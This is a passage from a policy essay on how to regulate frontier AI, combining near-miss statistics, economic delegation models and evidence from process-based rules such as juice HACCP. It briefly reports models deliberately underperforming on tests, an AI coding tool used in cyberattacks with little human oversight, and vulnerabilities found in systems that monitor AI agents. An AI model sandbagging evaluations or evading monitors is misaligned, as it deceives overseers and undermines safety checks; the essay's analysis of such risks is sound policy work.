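Shavell's usual answer is to combine lawsuits with rules. In the model, a regulator that cannot tell one firm's risk from another's sets a single standard for all of them, and liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires. If firms' assets are small enough relative to the harm, however, liability adds nothing, and firms take only the care the standard requires. A regulator can therefore improve on lawsuits while knowing less than the firms, but it must know the average harm and how much extra care reduces the chance of an accident. Nobody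 has good figures for either with frontier AI.

### Near misses and precursor events

If catastrophes are too rare to count, a regulator might count the smaller events that come before them. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that small failures happen continually in complex systems, and that safety devices and alert staff usually contain them. He argued that disasters happen when two or more of these failures combine in a way nobody expected. If he is right, regulators should have plenty of warnings to collect, but each one will look much like the harmless failures around it.

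In a simple model, the yearly rate of catastrophes is

r × c

where r is the number of near misses per year and c is the probability that a near miss turns into a catastrophe. Suppose AI developers have 100 near misses a year between them and one in 10,000 escalates. There would be a catastrophe about once a century, which is far too seldom to study, whereas a fall from 100 near misses to 50 would be visible within a year or two.

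If near misses fall by half, the danger halves only if c, the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe, stays the same, and c is nearly as hard to measure as the catastrophe rate itself. After 300 near misses without a disaster, the rule of three shows only that c is probably below 1%. At 100 near misses a year, that could still mean about one catastrophe a year. A company could also halve its near misses by preventing the easy ones, or by reporting fewer. Some indicators track the wrong danger, as injury rates did at the Texas City refinery before the 2005 explosion.

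The Transportation Research Board recommends that regulators and firms jointly collect data on precursors such as near misses, to track a rule's effects and help operators check their own risk management. But it cautions that precursors may not correlate closely enough with major accidents to support an enforceable limit. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer why its near misses had doubled, but would have a much weaker case for fining it for exceeding a fixed number of them.

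In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing most of the work and a small number of the break-ins succeeding. Nothing in the disclosure suggested harm near SB 53's thresholds, but the episode showed that one of the statute's routes to catastrophe, a cyberattack with little human oversight, can happen in practice. Outsiders could not estimate how often such attacks occur, because they saw only a case that the company had detected and chosen to publish, and could not tell how many others it had missed. SB 53 and some other laws now require companies to report incidents, which should reduce their discretion over disclosure but not the number of incidents they miss.

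Laboratory findings are another kind of precursor. The 2026 international report collected experiments in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests, which suggests one way safety checks could fail. But the researchers set up the conditions, so the results do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. For now, both kinds of evidence help a regulator decide where to look more than they help it judge whether the overall risk is rising.

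### Rarity hides the failures of process-based rules too

Critics of process-based rules object that years without a catastrophe cannot show whether a developer's process works, and the Transportation Research Board concedes the point. It writes that rules requiring management systems presume that steady attention to new risks reduces the chance of disaster, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically". US regulators of pipelines and offshore drilling both adopted such rules, and the Board finds it difficult to say whether either set of rules has reduced the risk.

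It concludes that regulators must choose on other grounds and be able to explain their choice without accident statistics. Much like Coglianese and Lazer, it favours detailed rules for well-understood dangers that most firms share. Where the danger comes from interactions specific to each site, it would also require firms to manage their own risks.

Offshore drilling gives this approach some support. The US regulator had encouraged companies to adopt safety management programmes since the mid-1990s and proposed making them compulsory in 2006. It finished the rule in October 2010, about six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. In the report's view, the weakness of the old rules was apparent in principle before the disaster, but not yet in the accident data. The regulator in effect waited for the explosion to provide that evidence. Such a weakness is easier to see afterwards, though,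 and the case does not show that the 2006 proposal would have prevented the blowout.

According to the report, process-based rules will probably work less well than their designers hope unless regulators can audit firms and motivate them to comply, and firms are capable of doing the analysis. For frontier AI, auditing is the doubtful part, and a period without catastrophes would not show that an agency was doing it badly.

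Rules that depend on counting catastrophes therefore do not work when catastrophes are rare, but rarity does not favour process-based rules over limits on things that inspectors can observe more often. Pipelines seldom rupture, but an inspector can check on any working day whether an operator has exceeded the pipeline's maximum pressure. The limit is useful because engineers understand how pressure bursts steel, and they learned much of that from testing pipe rather than from disasters. Frontier AI does not yet have a measure with such a well-understood connection to catastrophe.

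## Leaving decisions to better-informed firms whose interests differ

Most of the people who could develop such a measure work for AI developers, or need a developer's permission to study its models. Supporters of process-based rules take this as a reason to leave much of the decision to the developers. Their conclusion depends on how large the knowledge gap is and whether governments could close it. It also depends on when it makes sense to leave a decision to someone who knows more but wants something different. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s as the problem of delegation.

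### What outsiders learned inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the best public evidence on how much a developer knows that outsiders do not. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR study internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

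*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics, and the dates when most employees got access to models. Someone who watches only product launches would miss a model that is never released, even if it is already helping to build the next one. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

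In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have had little basis for that conclusion.

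The public still cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, also asked Anthropic for the full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence but does not rule out showing it to a committee in private. That seems to answer the company's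 stated reason, since a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. But sharing the report with more people gives thieves more targets. METR's *Updates* page records two security incidents at the evaluator in 2026, although METR believes that the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic's advantage lay more in having evidence than in understanding it. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal polls, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That differs from how fast the company improves its models, but it shows how much insiders' impressions can differ from a measured rate of about two.

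Outsiders have sometimes found problems that developers missed. In March 2026, a METR employee reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI in October.

### How much of the gap governments could close

Governments have spent little on this kind of expertise by the industry's standards. The UK started its AI institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, in 2023 with £100 million. The institute runs its own cyber tests on frontier models and has reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed the equivalent US body up to $10 million in 2024. By comparison, METR, a non-profit, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

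The US body, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also been unstable. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that its director resigned in July after three months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The article called the centre "tiny" and described concerns about its independence because staff were reporting to the White House. Congress may make it more stable. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding.

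Regulators could find it harder to hire enough skilled people than to pay them. By a rough calculation, a government would need about 20 people to cover eight developers all year at the intensity of METR's visit. At $1 million each, they would cost $20 million a year. METR was looking at only one question, so a regulator with ten such questions might need 200 people and $200 million, which is still less than the cost of many frontier systems. Keeping those people could be even harder than finding them. In September 2026 the chair of ARIA, a British public research agency, resigned after taking a role at Anthropic. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Parliament that officials had first tried to manage the conflict of interest by barring the chair from decisions that might benefit the company.

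Money also cannot buy access that a developer is free to refuse. In October, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices to use internal tools. It could decline METR's individual requests, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company kept the authority to require redactions. A legislature could remove this obstacle by giving inspectors a right to see the data.

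Even with more money and legal powers, regulators would still know somewhat less than developers. The developer trains the model, so it sees the results first and decides which experiments to run next. A well-staffed regulator with full access would probably be weeks or months behind. That is a large handicap when models improve from month to month, but a much smaller one than relying on whatever the company publishes. Much of today's gap therefore results from choices about spending and law, some of them made by the same legislators who cite the gap as a reason to leave decisions to developers.

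### Holmström's delegation problem

Even a generous government would know less than the developers for some time, so it would still have to decide how much to leave to them. Bengt Holmström set out the standard version of this problem in a 1977 thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). A regulator has the power to decide, but the right decision depends on a fact known only to a firm with different preferences. The regulator cannot pay the firm for good behaviour. It can only announce a set of permitted choices and let the firm pick the one it likes most. The problem is to find the best set.

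Let t be the right level of AI development for society, which could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Only the firm sees t. If the firm develops to level y, the regulator loses (y − t)². The firm would like to reach t + b, and it picks the permitted level closest to that. The bias, b, might reflect profits that go to the firm while others bear part of the risk, or limited liability, which caps what the firm can be made to pay. With b = 0.2, the regulator could do one of three things:

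- Fix the level itself. Its best choice is 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of t, which is 1/12, or 0.083.
- Give the firm full freedom. The firm always overshoots by 0.2, so the loss is b², or 0.040.
- Give the firm freedom up to a cap at 1 − b, or 0.8. The expected loss is b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.029.

To see where the cap comes from, call it c. The firm gets its preferred level whenever t is below c − b, and stops at c otherwise. The regulator's expected loss is

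(c − b) × b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

Raising the cap slightly changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. A more intuitive argument gives the same number. A cap at 0.8 stops the firm only when t is above 0.6. The average value of t in those cases is 0.8, so 0.8 is the level the regulator would choose if it knew only that t was above 0.6.

Of the three options, full freedom is closest to a process-based rule that lets the developer decide what its own analysis requires. The cap is a bright-line limit below which the developer is free to use its knowledge. Full freedom beats a fixed level as long as the firm's bias, b, is below about 0.29, but a well-placed cap always beats full freedom in this model because the bias is always in the same direction. Once b reaches 0.5, the best cap leaves the firm no discretion.

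### Asking the firm instead

The regulator might prefer to keep the decision and ask the firm for the value of t. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed why this works badly when nobody can check the answer. If the regulator believed whatever number it heard, the firm would report t + b. The regulator would learn to discount such reports, and the firm would exaggerate further. Only vague statements remain credible. In the example with b = 0.2, the firm can credibly tell the regulator only whether t is above or below 0.1. The regulator then chooses 0.55 if t is above 0.1 and 0.05 if it is below, and its expected loss is 0.061.

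That is worse than the 0.040 it would lose by giving the firm full freedom. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) generalised the comparison and found that handing over the decision beats asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the regulator's uncertainty. This is probably the best theoretical argument for leaving safety decisions to developers. If a regulator insists on deciding for itself, the firm may be vague about the information the regulator needs.

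The argument for delegating is weaker when someone can check the firm's statements. Anthropic's public claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" was the kind of coarse category that Crawford and Sobel predict, although commercial secrecy could explain it equally well. METR read the private figures and arrived at a more precise 1.97. A regulator with similar access would depend much less on what the firm chose to tell it, and would have less reason to let it decide.

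Later work examined whether the cap holds beyond the simple example. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, let the bias vary with t. They found that a continuous range of permitted choices remains best if the bias does not vary too sharply, but otherwise the regulator may do better to offer two options. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, gave more general conditions for a continuous range to be best and showed that these conditions hold when the two parties' preferences are close enough. They applied the results to the regulation of a monopolist with private information. A developer's bias could well grow with the power of its models, since the most capable ones may bring the largest profits, so a simple cap might not be exactly the right rule for AI.

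### When too much is worse than too little

Squared error treats too much development as no worse than too little, which is a poor description of catastrophic risk. Suppose instead that overshooting costs the regulator k times as much as undershooting by the same distance. The same calculation gives a best cap of

c = 1 − b√k

For k = 4 and b = 0.2, the cap falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The best fixed level also falls, from 0.5 to one third.

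| Regulator's expected loss, b = 0.2 | Overshooting equally costly (k = 1) | Overshooting four times as costly (k = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator fixes the level | 0.083 | 0.148 |
| Firm has full freedom | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Firm has freedom up to the best cap | 0.029 | 0.096 |

When the two errors were equally bad, giving the firm full freedom was twice as good as fixing the level. It is now slightly worse, although the firm knows just as much as before. At k = 16, the best cap is 0.2. A firm with a bias of 0.2 always wants at least that much, so the regulator in effect fixes the level. Nobody knows the right k for frontier AI. But people who think a catastrophe would be far worse than an equal amount of forgone progress should want developers to have little discretion near the dangerous end, even if they accept that developers are better informed.

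The regulator can set a useful cap without knowing t or placing the cap very accurately. When k = 1, any cap between 0.6 and 1.2 does at least as well as no cap. When k = 4, any cap above about 0.25 does better than no cap. This weakens the claim that a government must understand a technology as well as its developers do before it can set a useful limit. The regulator still needs a rough idea of the range of t, the size of the bias and how harmful each error is relative to the other. It also needs a way to measure the level of development, which is much harder in practice than in the model.

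### When the firm does not know either

Everything so far assumes that the firm sees t. If it knows no more than the regulator, its best guess is also 0.5, and its bias takes it to 0.5 + b. The regulator's expected loss under full freedom, with both errors equally costly, becomes

1/12 + b²

With b = 0.2, the loss from full freedom is 0.123, compared with 0.083 for a fixed level, because the regulator accepts the firm's bias and gains no information. If overshooting is four times as harmful as undershooting, the loss from full freedom rises to 0.466, more than three times the loss from the best fixed level. A cap at 0.6, which was right for a firm that knew t, would reduce this only to 0.309. A regulator that overestimates what the firm knows will therefore set its cap too high.

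Most real cases lie somewhere between full knowledge and none. Suppose the firm discovers t with probability q and otherwise learns nothing. For k = 1, full freedom beats a fixed level only if

q > 12b²

With b = 0.2, the firm must discover t at least 48% of the time. More generally, its knowledge must reduce the regulator's uncertainty, measured as variance, by more than b².

A developer can therefore know more than the regulator and still know too little about the danger to justify leaving a decision to it. Judging by the evidence from Anthropic, how much a developer knows probably differs by subject. The company knew its models' test scores and internal uses in detail that no outsider could match. It was much less sure what these facts implied about the pace of its own research, let alone about the chance of a catastrophe. The case for delegation is good for decisions that depend on detailed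 knowledge of the models and their uses, such as which monitoring tool works best with a particular model, but considerably weaker for deciding how far development can safely go.

### Freedom up to a hard quota

Developers may also learn about the danger as they go, and a regulator cannot know in advance what they will discover. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a new technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The firm develops it step by step, privately updates its beliefs, and may stop at any point, but it cannot undo what it has done. If the two were equally optimistic, the firm would want to go at least as far as the regulator. The regulator can tax development but does not know what the firm will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything, so it looks for the tax schedule with the best worst-case result.

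Under the best schedule, the firm pays a fixed fee to take part, nothing extra for further development up to a hard quota, and a prohibitive charge beyond it. Below the quota, the regulator can rely on the firm's decision to stop, because if a firm that likes development more than the regulator does is pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. A tax on each extra step there would not help, and might stop projects that the regulator would like to continue.

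The firm's good news is less useful than its bad news. A firm that wants to continue may have strong evidence of safety, in which case everyone would gain, or may be just optimistic enough to find the gamble worthwhile for itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no tax schedule can reliably separate these cases in the worst case, so the quota stops the firm in both.

A version of their first example shows how bad weak optimism can be. Suppose that developing to level L earns the firm L if the technology is beneficial and costs it L if it is harmful, while a harmful technology costs society an extra L². A firm that is 51% sure of a benefit expects to gain 0.02L, so it wants to go as far as it can. Society's expected gain is

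0.02L − 0.49L²

This is highest when L is about 0.02. At L = 10, society's expected loss is 48.8 while the firm's expected gain is 0.2, and the loss keeps growing with L. Without a quota, the regulator's worst case has no lower limit.

In the worst case for a broad class of schedules without such a quota, the firm would at some point receive bad news if the technology were harmful, and each step without bad news makes it just optimistic enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because the absence of disasters makes developers steadily more confident. A decade without disasters in frontier AI would make developers more confident in this way, even though it would be little evidence of the true risk.

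If the regulator also learns, the best policy adjusts the quota as the regulator becomes more or less confident of safety. The quota should respond only to the regulator's own beliefs, not to the firm's growing optimism. The regulator's expertise therefore becomes more valuable under a hard limit, because a government that learns nothing can never justify relaxing it. This is a good reason to fund public AI institutes, even for people who prefer fixed limits to discretion.

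Planning for the worst case is cautious, but it means that a firm with excellent evidence of safety must still stop at the quota, and society loses any benefits of going further. Someone who thought that developers usually learn the truth in time would accept a looser rule. To set the quota, the regulator needs a reasonable initial estimate of the danger. It must also be able to observe how far development has gone. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest the number of operations used in training as one possible measure for AI, but this has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, as reasoning models showed.

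### What the models leave out

In Holmström's problem, the firm's knowledge costs nothing, but real developers have to pay for safety research. In the example with b = 0.2 and k = 1, learning t improves the firm's own expected result by 0.083 if it has full freedom, by 0.062 under a cap at 0.8, and by only 0.021 under a cap at 0.6, because it would often have to stop at the cap whatever it learned. Strict limits can therefore reduce a developer's reason to investigate, which counts in favour of requiring the research by law.

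A regulator can also encourage research by limiting the choices open to a firm. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay 2005) shows that forbidding the middle options can help, even when the party setting the limits and the party making the choice want the same thing. An uninformed firm likes a compromise because a middle choice is never very wrong. If it must choose between clearly high and clearly low levels, it has more to gain from finding out which is right. A rule that lets a developer deploy a model if it can show that the model is safe, and otherwise bars any use of it, would have a similar effect. But such a rule would give a biased firm an incentive to look for evidence for the outcome it prefers, a problem that does not arise in Szalay's model.

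The standard models also have only one firm, but frontier developers race each other. Competition is likely to increase the bias, b, since a company that stops early may lose its market to one that continues. If rivalry doubles b from 0.1 to 0.2, the loss from full freedom at k = 1 rises fourfold, from 0.01 to 0.04. Developers might therefore favour a limit that binds all of them. White told Byrne's committee that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies to "pace the frontier" and had proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. This fits the idea that firms would slow down if their rivals had to, although a leading company might also gain from a limit that kept others from catching up.

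Comparing answers from several AI developers may not help a regulator. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) found that consulting a second expert always helps if the two experts are biased in opposite directions, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction. AI developers mostly lean the same way on how far development should go. A regulator would probably learn more from an evaluator with no stake in the product, or from a critic who wants less development, than from a second developer, provided that the evaluator or critic could see the evidence.

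The models' largest omission may be enforcement, since they assume that the regulator can commit itself to a cap and make the firm obey. Governments often change their minds, particularly when a successful company asks for a looser cap. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) considers a principal that cannot bind itself by contract but deals with a series of agents, so breaking its word today makes later agents trust it less. Letting agents decide up to a threshold can still be best when their interests differ only slightly from the principal's. This result offers some reassurance to a regulator that expects to oversee many generations of AI models, but less to one facing a single decision with irreversible results.

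Whether a firm obeys a cap depends on detection and penalties. Take a firm that sees t = 0.9 and would like to reach 1.1. Under a cap of 0.8, it loses 0.3², or 0.09. If the regulator catches one breach in ten, the penalty must exceed 0.9 in the same units before the firm prefers to comply, and a fine that large may be more than a legislature will allow or a company can pay. Catching even one AI breach in ten could be difficult if the limit applied to what developers build and the regulator monitored only what they sell. Anthropic's employees were using models that the company had not released, and METR could date the models' arrival only because the company supplied the records.

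## How process-based rules are supposed to work, and what they have achieved

Lawmakers who adopt a process-based rule try to change how a developer makes decisions. They require it to look for dangers it might otherwise ignore and then act on what it finds, but they do not have to measure how far it has gone to reduce risk. A developer may resist either step because both cost money, and acting often costs more than looking.

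### A safety plan for apple juice

In October 1996, unpasteurised apple juice carrying the bacterium E. coli O157:H7 made at least 66 people ill in the western United States and Canada and killed a 16-month-old girl. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a juice-safety programme the following August, as FDA's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001) recounts. The resulting rule requires juice makers to use HACCP, the same planning system that US meat plants had to adopt under the 1996 rules. Coglianese and Lazer describe its steps, which an apple juice plant might follow like this:

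1. The plant draws a flow chart of production, starting when the fruit arrives, and asks what could go wrong at each stage. One hazard is bacteria on the apples.
2. It finds the critical control points, the stages at which it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Heating the juice is one.
3. It sets a critical limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature and heating time.
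4. It decides how to check each limit and how often.
5. It writes down what it will do when a reading misses the limit. It must find and remove the cause, bring the heater back under control, prevent a repeat and keep the affected juice off the market.
6. It checks whether the whole plan works, and keeps records that inspectors can read.

The juice rule also sets a minimum result. eCFR's *Process controls*, the official text of that part of the rule, requires the plan to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur in the juice by a factor of at least 100,000. A batch that started with a million of these microbes could end with no more than ten. The plant identifies the microbe and chooses the treatment, but the FDA decides how well the treatment must work. According to NC State's *Juice HACCP (21 CFR Part 120)*, the law treats juice as adulterated if the processor lacks a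 HACCP system or fails to carry it out correctly.

### Plans that firms may ignore

Massachusetts requires much less of firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals. Under its Toxics Use Reduction Act, they must analyse how chemicals flow through their plants, write a plan to use less of them, have a state-authorised planner certify it, and send the state a report, but they do not have to carry out the plan. The plans are also confidential, so neighbours cannot use them to pressure a plant.

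The state believed that many firms wasted chemicals without noticing, and would save money if they were made to look for the waste. This seems to have been at least partly right. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 1997 survey in which about 80% of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But a plant that replaced one solvent would count the same in that figure as one that redesigned its whole production line.

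### When a firm will plan, and when it will act

Coglianese and Lazer use a two-stage model to explain when a law like this is enough. In the first stage, the firm decides whether to plan. Planning costs Cp, and a firm that refuses to plan faces an expected penalty of P1, the penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator imposes it. In the second stage, the firm knows what its plan involves and decides whether to carry it out. Carrying it out is worth M, which may be negative, and shelving it brings an expected penalty of P2.

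The firm will carry out its plan if

M > −P2

and it will plan in the first place if

E(M) − Cp > −P1

where E(M) is what the firm expects, before planning, to gain or lose in the second stage. If there are no penalties, only the good outcomes count towards E(M), because the firm can ignore any plan that would lose money. This gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the law must enforce |
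|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| B | No | Yes | Planning |
| C | Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| D | No | No | Both |

The Massachusetts law assumes scenario B. Coglianese and Lazer think scenario D is probably the most common, and they include food safety in it. Investigators often cannot trace an illness to a particular plant, so plants gain too little from preventing illness.

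In scenario C, a law that enforces only the second stage can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it, and otherwise expects to find nothing useful. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that helps only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. E(M) becomes

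0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the firm will refuse to plan even if planning is free. The public loses both changes, including the one that would have paid for itself.

A lower penalty for shelving plans would not solve this. The firm will make the $2 million change only if the expected penalty for shelving it is at least that much, but any expected penalty above $1 million means the firm can expect to lose money by planning. The regulator also has to penalise the failure to plan, by more than $100,000 plus the cost of planning. It has to be able to see the analysis too, because a firm that finds an expensive problem has a reason to hide it.

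### Testing a model for a dangerous capability

An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides whether to test a new model for a dangerous capability, such as helping to make biological weapons. Suppose thorough testing costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw whose repair is worth $30 million to the developer. Testing also has a 10% chance of revealing the dangerous capability, and the law would then require safeguards and a delay that together cost $200 million.

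Without that law, the developer expects to gain $1 million from testing, so it tests, though it may then do nothing about what it finds. With the law, it expects to lose $19 million by testing, so the regulator would need an expected penalty above $19 million for skipping the test. If the regulator caught only half of the developers that skipped, the fine would have to exceed $38 million.

A weak test is a bigger problem than a missing one because it is harder to spot. If a weak test, with fewer attempts or poorer tools, costs $200,000 and finds each kind of problem a tenth as often as a full one, the developer expects to lose only $1.9 million. It saves about $17 million by choosing the weak test, and a penalty for not testing will not change that choice unless the regulator can tell the two tests apart.

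These figures assume that the developer sees little danger to itself in an undiscovered capability. A developer that feared a ruinous disaster would want the safeguards and might need only a push to test, as in scenario B. But because a developer can lose only what it owns, it may not want the safeguards even when the danger to the public justifies them. It must then be compelled at the second stage too, and it has a financial reason not to look very hard for the capability.

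### Evidence from toxic releases and food

The best evidence that process-based rules can work comes from laws like the one in Massachusetts. Fourteen states adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s, and *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, tracking just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. Plants under the laws reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. An earlier version of the study put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants, according to *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash).

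The comparison with other states matters because pollution was falling in many places anyway. Massachusetts credited its law with at least part of a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and an 87% fall in releases. But many New England states without comparable programmes also did better than the national average. Simple before-and-after figures can also be misleading. Members of a voluntary US programme for metal-finishing firms reported large improvements since 1992, but the programme began in 1998, and many of the improvements came before that.

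Bennear's result is limited because it measures releases by weight, and a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another. It also relies on the plants' own reports of their releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of state and federal pollution-prevention programmes, finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. It also argues that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

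*The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) estimates that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. The study uses federal data on illnesses and outbreaks from 1998 to 2008 and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in the regulated group with the change in a group the rule did not cover. The data include several years before and after the rule, which took effect in stages between 2002 and 2004, with the smallest firms last, according to FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide*.

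The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which criticises the rule, reports that the FDA expected it to cost $23 million a year after the first year. That would be about $45,000 to $50,000 for each illness prevented. Minor and Parrett find that the benefits compare favourably with the estimated cost, presumably because some of those illnesses would have been severe or fatal.

It is less clear that planning prevented them. The Mercatus Center argues that the solution for juice was pasteurisation, not HACCP. Whatever the quality of its hazard analysis, a juice maker that had never heated its product would probably have had to start heating it, or find something equally effective, to meet the 100,000-fold requirement. The study is therefore evidence for a process-based rule that includes a strict performance limit, but it cannot show how much each part contributed.

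The early figures for meat are even weaker evidence. Coglianese and Lazer report that Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60% from baseline after HACCP, depending on the product, and that illness from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Neither figure has a control group, and the government introduced Salmonella limits in the same set of rules. They also cite a 40% fall in damage claims in the chemical industry between 1987 and 1997, but the workplace-safety rule for chemical plants dates only from 1992.

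Coglianese and Nash, summarising a conference at Harvard, found that the effects of process-based strategies ranged from clearly positive to none. One of the studies surveyed 3,200 manufacturing plants. Those that had adopted environmental management systems because their customers required it reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than plants without such systems, but no significant difference in other respects. Some conference participants suspected that managers' commitment mattered more than the systems. If they are right, the systems may achieve much less when the law requires them than when firms adopt them willingly.

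The effects may also fade. The Transportation Research Board found research suggesting that required planning becomes a paperwork exercise for at least some firms once they have dealt with the easier problems. A study that follows plants for only a rule's first few years could therefore overstate the long-run benefit.

### Why these results say little about catastrophes

Coglianese and Crum cite studies by Bennear and by Minor and Parrett as evidence that process-based rules reduce risk, but warn that good results are never guaranteed. Both studies measured common events. Thousands of plants release chemicals every year, and contaminated food regularly makes people ill.

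A rough calculation shows how many events a researcher needs. Suppose there are N independent events in the years before a rule, and the rule halves their rate, so that about N/2 occur in an equal period afterwards. The variance of such a count is about equal to its average, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.5N). For the fall to be at least twice its standard error,

N/2 ≥ 2√(1.5N)

which gives N ≥ 24. The researcher needs about 24 events before the rule and 12 after it. If the event happens once a decade, that means 240 years of data on each side.

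Events must also be independent to count separately. The 66 people who fell ill in 1996 were part of a single outbreak, so they count as closer to one event than to 66. For the same reason, Minor and Parrett's estimate is probably less certain than its narrow range suggests.

Researchers would struggle to repeat Bennear's study for frontier AI, even using outcomes that are common enough to measure, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards or how quickly a developer fixes a reported weakness. Bennear's study covered 31,000 plants, many of them in states without the law. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and a single state's law can cover most of them, leaving almost none for comparison.

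Many participants at the Harvard conference agreed that the largest environmental gains depend on big capital investments or a markedly different business strategy, and doubted that process-based strategies alone could bring these about. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is delaying or cancelling a profitable model. The pollution studies make it plausible that a planning duty would lead developers to find and adopt cheap safeguards, but they give much less reason to expect that a developer would withhold a model on the basis of its own analysis.

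### How specific the duties should be

Lawmakers who want a process-based rule still have to decide how much to prescribe. Massachusetts asks firms for "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is much more detailed and lists eight subjects that written operating procedures must cover, including start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections.

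A vague process-based rule is hard to enforce fairly because neither the firm nor the inspector knows what counts as enough, while a very detailed one removes the flexibility that was the reason for choosing this kind of rule. The FDA has tried a middle course for seafood, combining a general rule with detailed, non-binding guidance. A firm may depart from the guidance if it can show scientifically that its own method is adequate, but firms may come to treat such guidance as binding.

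Regulators have differed on how detailed these rules should be. The US pipeline regulator added detail after some operators performed poorly and others found the requirements ambiguous, according to the Transportation Research Board. British and Norwegian offshore regulators kept their rules general because they feared that too much direction would weaken operators' sense of responsibility. For AI, the example of the weak test suggests that detail is most useful in the duty to test. A law could specify how hard testers must try to bring out a dangerous capability while leaving the choice of safeguards open.

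Coglianese and Crum would make duties stricter for AI tools that can do more harm or have a bad record. For example, if developers know that a training set or design tends to leak sensitive information, the law might require more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure or official approval of the firm's plan.

### Approval in advance or inspection afterwards

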